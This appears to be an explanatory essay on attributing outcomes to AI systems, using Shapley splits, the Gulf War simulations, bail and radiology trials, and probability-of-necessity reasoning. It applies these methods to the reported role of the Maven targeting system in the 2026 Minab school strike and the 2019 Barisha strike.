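The Shapley split doesn't predict what would happen if the company removed one part. Suppose the AI and the training help one helpdesk only when combined, so it resolves 50 requests with neither, 50 with either one alone and 85 with both. At another helpdesk, either one is enough, so it resolves 50 requests with neither and 85 with one or both. The Shapley split credits the AI with 17.5 resolved requests at each helpdesk, but removing the AI would reduce the first helpdesk's total by 35 and leave the second's unchanged.

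The split also depends on how the company counts the parts. Suppose the training in the original example consists of two courses that work only if staff take both. The three parts can then be added in six orders. The AI adds 25 in the two orders where it comes last and 5 in the other four, so its average is (2 × 25 + 4 × 5) / 6 = 11.7. Its credit falls from 15 to 11.7 although nothing about the helpdesk has changed.

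For Somalia, the method would attribute about 40 of the 54 extra deaths to the larger number of strikes and 14 to deadlier strikes. This split would not show how many people would have lived if only the number of strikes or only their deadliness had changed.

### Why so few coalition soldiers died in 1991

The best-known dispute about how causes interact in war concerns the ground fighting in the Gulf War. The coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240, fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, and even the most accurate published forecast had been too high by a factor of three. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that advanced technology and unskilled opponents together caused the low losses, and that neither would have done so alone.

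Technology alone doesn't explain the record well. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks, without the thermal sights or modern armour of the Army's M1A1 tanks, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s usually lost mock battles against skilled opponents with simulated Soviet-type tanks. A difference in skill doesn't seem to be enough either, because earlier armies that fought much less skilled opponents lost at least ten times as large a share of their soldiers.

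Biddle argues that new technology made mistakes more damaging. The Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles revealed the tanks' positions from thousands of metres away, and American shells went straight through the sand. A tank below ground level would have been hidden from thermal sights. The Guard's forward posts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. Iraqi crews had learned during weeks of bombing to shelter outside their tanks, so when the ground attack surprised them, many of the tanks were empty.

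### Fighting one battle eight times

Biddle tested this explanation on the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, American cavalry attacked a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm, destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. Researchers reconstructed the movements of every vehicle. The Institute for Defense Analyses then re-ran the battle in a simulator called Janus, correcting Iraqi mistakes, removing American advantages or making the Americans less skilful.

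| Iraqi mistakes | American thermal sights | American control of the air | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| No warning | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Poor positions | Yes | Yes | about 2 |
| Neither | Yes | Yes | almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No | Yes | 16 |
| Poor positions | No | Yes | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No | No | 40 |
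| Poor positions and no warning, against a straggling American advance | Yes | Yes | more than 25 |

Correcting one Iraqi mistake raised American losses by at most 3 vehicles, but correcting both raised them by almost 50. Either mistake alone was enough for the Americans to exploit with their technology. A Shapley split would attribute roughly half of the increase from correcting both to each mistake, although correcting only one would have barely helped the Iraqis.

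The table lacks a run with a skilled defence and neither American advantage. Call its unknown result x. The technology alone would cut losses from x to about 50, and the Iraqi mistakes alone would cut them from x to 40. Together they cut losses to 2. The interaction is what they save together beyond the sum of their separate savings:

(x − 2) − (x − 50) − (x − 40) = 88 − x

The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles in the battle, so x can't exceed 68 and the interaction is at least about 20 vehicles. The missing run could therefore change the size of the interaction but not reduce it to zero.

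These numbers depend on the simulator's accuracy. Its ordinary run came close to the real battle, with an average of 2 vehicles lost instead of 1. But Janus gives every crew American skill unless the analyst programs a mistake, so the run without the two mistakes has the Americans fighting a nearly faultless army with Iraqi equipment. The rise to almost 50 measures the effect of that level of skill, and reaching it would take far more than digging better positions.

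The direction of Biddle's finding is plausible, but the figure of 50 also depends on how the simulated Iraqis dug in. Biddle assumed positions in which a tank stays completely hidden until its crew sees a target. When the US Army ran its own simulations with positions that left the turrets exposed, its results looked more like the runs in which the Iraqis corrected only one mistake.

### The replies and Biddle's answer

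In 1997 the journal International Security published three replies and a short answer by Biddle, *The Gulf Debate Redux*. His longer answer, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), goes through the critics' arguments point by point.

According to Biddle, Daryl Press argued that either technology or skill would have been enough. Press thought the war was like the helpdesk where either part gives 85, while Biddle thought it was closer to the one that needs both. Press cited a battle at Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack without loss, as evidence that skill was enough. He cited Wadi al-Batin, where American tanks won at close range, as evidence that their armour was enough.

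Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mainly defending, which is safer than attacking a prepared position. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks showed little skill, scoring only 4 to 11 hits in total, but still knocked out four M1A1s. He also noted that Press was explaining a one-sided victory, while his own article explained an exceptionally low loss rate. This difference may resolve much of the dispute, because either cause could have been enough to win the war even if the low losses required both.

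The battles can't show whether technology would have been enough against a skilled enemy, because no Iraqi unit was skilled. The records lack overlap, as they did for the emergency scans that nobody read without the AI. The evidence has to come from exercises, simulations and other wars.

*The Linkage of Air and Ground Power in the Future of Conflict* (Keaney, 1997) gave more of the credit to air power. According to Biddle, Keaney objected that 73 Easting was unusual because few Iraqi units had massed to defend a front. Biddle answered that the battle involved only about 100 of at least 1,200 armoured vehicles in the Iraqi blocking force, and that attacks on the rest went much the same way. Bourque's *Correcting Myths about the Persian Gulf War* also concludes that the Republican Guard fought "bravely but ineptly", which counts against the idea that bombing had already broken its will.

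Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle relied on a simulation of one short battle. This is unfair to his article as a whole, since most of it uses other evidence, but only the simulation shows what happens when the same battle is fought with one cause removed. They also thought that bombing had caused much of the Iraqis' incompetence. If so, bombing worked partly by making the Iraqis less skilled, and air power deserves some of the credit that Biddle gave to skill.

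Biddle answered that the Iraqis had fought no better in their war with Iran, when they faced almost no threat from the air. That is good evidence that bombing did not create their poor skills. But he himself describes crews who left their tanks because of the bombing, so Mahnken and Watts have a point about that weakness.

Mahnken and Watts offered "situation awareness", an accurate picture of the battlefield, as a better explanation. Biddle thought it was too vague to test. He also noted that in both battles Mahnken and Watts cited, the Iraqis had surprised the coalition and still lost.

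Biddle concluded that the United States should not pay for newer weapons by cutting training. Buyers of AI face the same choice between technology and training. The Army corps that used 20 people to match a much larger targeting cell had practised with Maven repeatedly, so a unit with less practice might gain far less from the same software.

### Person, AI and both

A person and an AI can also be two causes of one result, but an evaluator can usually compare only the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The interaction formula doesn't apply because it also needs a case with neither, and somebody or something has to make the decision.

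Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, an AI reads 88 correctly, and the radiologist with the AI's advice reads 85 correctly. The advice adds 5 correct readings, but the hospital would have gotten 3 more by using the AI alone. It would not find this out if it tested only the radiologist with and without advice.

The radiologist and the AI together do worse than the AI alone because of the scans on which they disagree. Suppose both are right on 72 scans, only the radiologist on 8, only the AI on 16, and neither on 4. If the radiologist keeps every answer they agree on, their total of 85 means she picked the right answer on 85 − 72 = 13 of the 24 disagreements. Tossing a coin would have got 12 right on average, and always believing the AI would have got 16. Perfect judgement about whom to believe would have raised the total to 96, so the hospital has more to gain from helping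 her decide when to trust the AI than from a slightly better AI.

These comparisons are harder when a decision determines which outcomes we can observe. For example, an American judge may release a defendant before trial or require cash bail, and a risk score may predict whether the defendant will miss court. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court without it. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues deal with this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees the AI's recommendation, and the judge always makes the final decision.

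An invented trial shows how this works. Each group has 1,000 defendants.

| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released and came to court | 560 | 540 |
| Released and missed court | 140 | 120 |
| Had to pay bail | 300 | 340 |

Because defendants were randomly assigned, about the same number in each group would miss court if released. The AI group has 20 fewer of them among the released, so it must have 20 more among those who had to pay bail, and those are correct decisions. By the same reasoning, 20 more defendants who would have come to court also had to pay bail, and those are mistakes. The total number of mistakes is unchanged, so the AI has made the judge stricter but not more accurate. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of mistake is worse. The calculation assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

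The researchers applied the method to a real trial of a risk score. The recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. These findings cover one tool in one kind of court, and a better predictor might do better.

The algorithm never decided cases on its own, so how well it would have done alone is known only within limits. Suppose that, in the judge-alone group, the AI would have released 110 defendants from whom the judge required bail. If all 110 would have come to court, the AI would have made 110 fewer mistakes than the judge on these cases, and if none would have, it would have made 110 more. Where the judge released someone the AI would not have, the records show whether the defendant came to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives formulas for the narrowest limits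 that the data allow.

### Limits on the effect without a new trial

Running a new trial for every update to a system is rarely feasible. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on the effect of a new prediction model by running it on the cases from an earlier trial. If there has been no trial, it uses records from before any AI was introduced. Both methods require knowing the right answer for every case, such as the patient's true diagnosis, and a prediction must not change that answer.

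Their method rests on four further assumptions:

- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one.
- People trust a more accurate model more, so its correct predictions do at least as much good and its wrong ones at least as much harm.
- When the model stays neutral, for instance by raising no alert, the outcome does not depend on how accurate the model is.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

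Here is an invented example with no earlier trial. A hospital has the records of 100 past patients and runs a new alert on them. Its limits for the number who would recover are these:

| What the alert would have done | Patients | Recovered without AI | Fewest with AI | Most with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed silent | 70 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Fired correctly | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Fired wrongly | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
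| All patients | 100 | 82 | 73 | 92 |

Correct alerts can't make things worse, so at least 10 of those 20 patients recover. Wrong alerts can't make things better, so at most 9 of those 10 recover. The alert's effect is therefore between 9 fewer recoveries and 10 more. Without the assumption about correct predictions, the limits would be 63 and 93.

With old records alone, the limits will always include no effect, because the old result always falls within them. The hospital can learn that the alert would reduce recoveries by at most 9, which may be enough to justify a trial, but it can't learn that the alert would help. An earlier trial of a similar model can narrow the limits enough to show a benefit.

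Zhang and colleagues tested the method on data from a bail experiment, simulating the decisions and outcomes so that they knew the true answer. They scored outcomes from 0 to 1, taking off points for missed court dates and for bail. The table compares the width of their limits with the width of those from an earlier method that ignores whether predictions are correct.

| Data used and new model tested | Limits | True value | Width | Width, earlier method |
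|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of an older model; new version alerts on 46% of defendants | 0.616–0.737 | 0.728 | 0.121 | 0.362 |
| Trial of an older model; same score alerts on 80% | 0.430–0.761 | 0.726 | 0.331 | 0.704 |
| No trial; cautious alert threshold | 0.624–0.764 | 0.696 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| No trial; low alert threshold | 0.349–0.803 | 0.695 | 0.454 | 0.802 |

The limits contained the true value every time and were much narrower than before, but they widened as the model raised more alerts. The simulated judges responded to alerts in a regular way, so the simulation shows that the calculation works when people behave as expected.

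The first assumption can fail. Mammography software, for example, can do harm by correctly finding a cancer that needed no treatment. A doctor who dislikes the software may also do the opposite of what it recommends. With trial data, an evaluator can look at cases where one model was right and the other wrong. If patients did better under the model that was wrong, the assumption is false. Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption, and a hospital with only its old records can't run the test because it has no second group.

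### Introducing the parts in different orders

The best way to learn what each part of a bundle does is to give some sites one part without the others. Suppose a company wants to introduce the AI and training from the first example at many offices, where success is rising by 2 points every two months for unrelated reasons. It randomly assigns the offices to three groups.

| Offices | January–February | March–April | May–June |
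|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Neither: 50 | AI: 57 | Both: 89 |
| Group B | Neither: 50 | Training: 62 | Both: 89 |
| Group C | Neither: 50 | Neither: 52 | Neither: 54 |

Comparing offices in the same months removes the trend. In March and April, the AI alone adds 57 − 52 = 5 points and training alone adds 62 − 52 = 10. In May and June, the two together add 89 − 54 = 35. The evaluator needs these results to calculate the interaction.

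If the company had rolled out the parts everywhere in Group A's order, it would have seen a rise of 7 points after the AI and a further 32 after the training. In Group B's order, it would have seen a rise of 12 points after the training and a further 27 after the AI. Either way, the part added last would have got most of the credit.

Three parts make eight combinations, but three groups can cover them all if each starts with a different part. The helpdesk that got an AI assistant, looser refund rules and new colleagues could have done it like this:

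| Offices | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Nothing new | Assistant | Assistant and refund rules | All three |
| Group B | Nothing new | Refund rules | Refund rules and new staff | All three |
| Group C | Nothing new | New staff | New staff and assistant | All three |

The company would still need a fourth group that gets none of the parts until later, to show how results change over time without them. Each group also needs several offices, for the same reason that a trial of an AI tutor needs many classes.

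Interactions take a lot of data to measure. With 100 requests under each of the four arrangements in the first example, the standard error of the 20-point interaction is about 9 points, so its 95% range runs from about 2 to 38. The AI's average effect across trained and untrained staff has a standard error half as large, so the company would need four times as many requests to measure the interaction as precisely.

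The order itself can matter. If Group B did better than Group A in May and June, that would suggest staff learn to use the AI better when training comes first. The company could then train new staff before giving them the AI.

The effect of removing a part can also differ from the effect of adding it, because staff may have learned from it, as the support agents at the software company seem to have done. If the company in this example switches the AI off at a few randomly chosen offices where staff have had both parts for a year, successes may not fall all the way from 85 to 60. If the staff have learned enough from the AI to still resolve 75 requests without it, cancelling it would reduce successes by 10 instead of 25, at least until new people replace those staff.

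## Judging one success or one failure

A company can switch off its AI at a few offices and see what changes. But nobody can rerun the day of a patient's death or a missile strike without the AI, so an investigator has to work out what would have happened in that one case.

A cause is necessary for an event if the event would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it was enough by itself to bring the event about. Suppose a hospital's software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and a nurse gives it because the pharmacist who normally checks doses is off sick. If the pharmacist would have caught the mistake, the software's error and the pharmacist's absence were both necessary, and neither was sufficient. If a doctor had separately written down the same wrong dose, the software's error would not have been necessary, because the nurse would have given that dose anyway.

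### The probability of necessity

Sometimes an evaluator can estimate how likely it is that a failure needed the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of cases fail with the AI and 4% of the same kind of case fail without it. The probability of necessity is the chance that a case which failed with the AI would have succeeded without it. If there is no confounding, it is at least

(6 − 4) / 6 = 1/3

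The true figure may be higher, because the AI may prevent some failures while causing others. All three rows in this table are consistent with the same two failure rates.

| In 1,000 cases, the AI | Fail with or without it | Fail only with it | Fail only without it | Share of the 60 failures that needed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never prevents a failure | 40 | 20 | 0 | 33% |
| Prevents a few | 30 | 30 | 10 | 50% |
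| Prevents every failure that staff would have had | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100% |

Even a perfect randomised trial can't tell these rows apart, because it measures only the 60 and the 40. So a court that asks whether the AI "more likely than not" caused a failure can rely on the rates alone only if the AI at least doubles the risk.

Accounting for confounding can lower the minimum probability that the AI caused a failure. If the AI got harder cases, and 6% of them failed with it but 5% would have failed without it, the minimum is (6 − 5) / 6, or 17%. This minimum applies to a failure picked at random. If the logs show that staff never opened the AI's recommendation in a particular case, the probability for that case is close to zero.

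The probability of sufficiency is the chance that using the AI would have made a case fail, given that the case succeeded without it. With the same rates, it lies between (6 − 4) / 96 ≈ 2% and 6 / 96 ≈ 6%. An AI can therefore be a necessary cause of many failures while rarely being enough to cause one.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

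The reported death tolls differ. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, while a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave 168. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) treats this as the total, but Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, treats it as the number of children and reports another 14 adults killed.

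The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. Lawmakers say the officer in charge submitted a first version in April. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, and the four causes below have been reported but not established.

Outdated military records labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Officers are supposed to check old target data against newer imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by Oman Observer. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

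Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The alerts were part of the platform the military uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

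**Cuts to civilian-protection staff.** According to Michigan Public (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made a 90% cut to the teams that help commanders check targets. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's main centre for this work shrank from 40 staff to 9 during 2025.

The fullest account of the AI's role in the Minab strike is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much, and that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site.

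### Would removing each cause have prevented the strike?

To call any of these a cause of the strike, an investigator needs evidence that the strike would not have happened without it.

| Change | Evidence that the change would have prevented the strike |
|---|---|
| The database lists the site as a school | Planners dropped other sites once the database listed them as schools |
| Commanders act on the warnings | Fresh checks of other targets with the same warning exposed errors, and recent images of this site look like a school to an analyst who has not been told |
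| The civilian-protection teams keep their staff | Before the cuts, the teams reviewed fixed targets like this one and used sources other than the faulty database |
| Planners have no Maven, or trust it less | Logs show that Maven put the site on the first-day list, and analysts who don't see its recommendation reject the same file more often |

The evidence is strongest for the outdated record as the cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes military experts as saying that planners would have removed the site from the list if they had identified it as a school. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which makes a stray missile less likely and is consistent with a mistaken label. Correcting the record would have made no difference if the planners already knew about the school, so an investigator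 should look for any sign that they did.

The argument that ignoring the warnings caused the failure depends on what a new check would have found. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a careful check would probably have exposed the mistake. A hurried check might only have confirmed that the Revolutionary Guard still used the block, since it did still use the neighbouring buildings.

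The staff cuts are harder to link to this particular strike. The centre lost 31 people, but that doesn't show that any of them would have seen this file. The teams at the military commands are more relevant because they worked on target planning, but a team that consulted the same database would have read the same wrong label. Their old review records would show how often they checked other sources and how often commanders took their advice.

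An investigator also has to define the event. If a check had delayed the attack by a week without correcting the label, it would have prevented the strike of 28 February but perhaps not a later strike on the same school.

### "The AI did it" and "people did it"

People offered both explanations within weeks of the strike. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, blames a military AI system, "reportedly Claude". The entry is poor evidence, because an AI wrote it and its explanation says that no direct harm had occurred. Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026) argues that the public debate about Claude overlooked Maven, the system the military actually used for targeting.

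Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably an ordinary human mistake. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts for missing the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school. He reports that the site was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades.

These explanations can all be true, because an event can have several necessary causes. Analysts may have left the wrong label in the database, Maven may have put the mislabeled site on a list of recommended targets, and commanders may have approved the list without a new check. If the strike needed all three, each has a probability of necessity of 100%. Blaming the analysts more does not reduce Maven's causal role, just as the pharmacist's absence does not reduce the role of the software that recommended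 the wrong dose.

The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. That is probably right, but Maven could still have been a cause, because it affects results only through recommendations that people approve. The commanders' decision could also have been a cause, even though Maven recommended the site.

Maven was not a necessary cause if planners would have struck the school that day without it. They might have, since the site was probably on the old list and they clearly wanted to hit the base next door. But Maven reportedly cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Without it, the first day's list might have been shorter, or the staff might have had to look at each site more closely. The published evidence doesn't show which is more likely, so Maven's role is uncertain even if everything Bloomberg's sources said is true.

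Albergotti also argues that an AI would probably not have made this error, because it could have compared old and new images or searched the internet. That argument is about AI that checks targets, whereas Bloomberg's sources described AI that recommended them. The strike may have happened only because AI recommended the target and no automated system checked it. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command and Palantir have since changed Maven to flag inconsistencies in the intelligence, though it still can't correct the underlying databases.

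Errors of this kind also happen without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. But the Vincennes case doesn't show that the Minab strike would have happened without Maven. Similarly, people get diabetes without taking Lipitor, but that did not decide whether Lipitor had caused one woman's diabetes.

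### The vehicle at Barisha

An earlier strike in Syria has a clearer link to the software. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near Barisha. Shabibi reports that most American surveillance was watching the compound when Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that people had missed. The commander on the ground then called in an attack. It killed two farm workers on their way home and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat.

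At Minab, the site had been in military records for years, so planners could have found it without Maven. At Barisha, the vehicle was moving, and the people watching had not seen it. If Shabibi's account is right, the detection was probably necessary for the attack, though somebody might still have noticed the vehicle a minute later. If there was a 20% chance of that, and the commander would have reacted in the same way, the probability of necessity is 80%.

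In this account, the software made no mistake, because there really was a vehicle. The deadly error was to treat the men in it as a threat, and Shabibi does not attribute that judgement to Maven. A system can therefore be a necessary cause of harm even when its output is correct, and investigators who look only for AI errors would miss its role. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

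### Tracing a chain of events

The method in both examples is to list each step between the AI's output and the event, find the evidence for each step, and ask whether it would have happened without the step before. The causal connection between the output and the event can be weaker than the individual steps suggest. In an invented case, a hospital's AI rates a scan as low risk, so one radiologist reads it instead of two. She misses a cancer, and the patient later dies.

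| Link | Evidence | Chance that the link holds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI, a second radiologist would have read the scan | The hospital's old rules | 95% |
| The second radiologist would have found the cancer | 5 of 10 radiologists find it when shown the scan without being told | 50% |
| Earlier treatment would have saved the patient | Survival rates for similar cancers | 40% |

If the AI could have affected her death only in this way, and the links are independent, the probability that it was necessary is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 19%. If the logs show that a second radiologist did read the scan, that alone rules out the AI causing the death by this route.

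Hindsight makes missed signs look more obvious than they were. Now that we know the building in Minab was a school, a warning about old data seems impossible to ignore. How much it should have stood out at the time depends on how many other targets had the same warning. If 20 of 1,000 had it, checking them all would have been easy, but if 600 had it, commanders would have had to delay much of the first day's bombing. Ignoring the warnings could still have been wrong in that case, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

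Repeating the decision with people who don't know the outcome can reduce hindsight bias. Suppose 40 analysts each receive 50 old target files, including the school's as it stood the day before the strike. Half of the analysts also get recent images, as if a commander had acted on the warning. If 15 of the 20 without recent images (75%) approve the school as a target, and 3 of the 20 with them (15%) do, the probability that the missing check was necessary for the approval is at least (75 − 15) / 75 = 80%. The same experiment could test over-reliance on AI by showing Maven's recommendation to only half of the analysts. The organisers would have to disguise the site, because many analysts would recognise Minab. The test couldn't fully reproduce the pressure of the first day of a war.

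Missing logs are a second limit. After the strike on al-Qaim in 2024, the military said there was no indication that AI had been used. But Airwars found that the military's assessments of civilian harm don't cover the technology used to choose a target, so its statement is hard to check. There seems to be much more evidence for Minab. The database entry, the warnings, Maven's recommendations and the approvals should all have left records, and investigators have already interviewed the people involved. President Trump said he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report", and he is right that nobody can be certain what would have happened without one of the causes.

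Investigators may also have a stake in the answer. Cohen reports that Central Command, which carried out the strike, restricted access to those interviews and had held the report since April. By early July, nobody had ordered the final stage of the damage assessment, which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally carries out. A US official replied that an independent inquiry, led by an officer from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage. This is reasonable because the agency oversees the target databases that seem to have been wrong, so it also has a stake. But an outside investigator helps the public only if the command under investigation can't withhold the findings.

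The anonymous sources may also have a stake in who gets blamed. An officer who approved targets has a reason to blame the software, and someone who works on military AI has a reason to blame the analysts. Publishing the logs would be more useful than any number of further interviews.

### When things go well

Successes rarely get this scrutiny. O'Connor writes that Maven also helped with the first-day strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Crediting Maven with his death requires the same evidence as blaming it for the school. An investigator would need to know where the information about his location came from, whether planners had it before Maven processed it, and whether they could have attacked in time without the software. American and Israeli intelligence had presumably been watching Khamenei closely for years, so they probably had other ways to find him. Maven is therefore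 less likely to have been necessary for his death than for the attack on the vehicle at Barisha.

The probability of necessity also applies to successes, and it is often low when success is common. In the earlier invented example, ambulance software raised survival from 80% to 85%. If there is no confounding, the chance that a given survivor needed the software is at least (85 − 80) / 85, or about 6%, and at most 20 / 85, or about 24%, because only 20 in 100 patients would have died without it.

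Investigating only failures has the opposite effect and makes a good system look harmful. Suppose an AI lowers the failure rate from 6% to 4%. Of 1,000 cases, 60 would have failed without it. The AI prevents 30 of those failures and causes 10 others, so 40 cases fail. Investigators who study all 40 will find the 10 failures the AI caused but miss the 30 it prevented, which are among the 960 successes. If they also trace 100 successes chosen at random, they should expect to find about 3 of the prevented failures (100 × 30 / 960).
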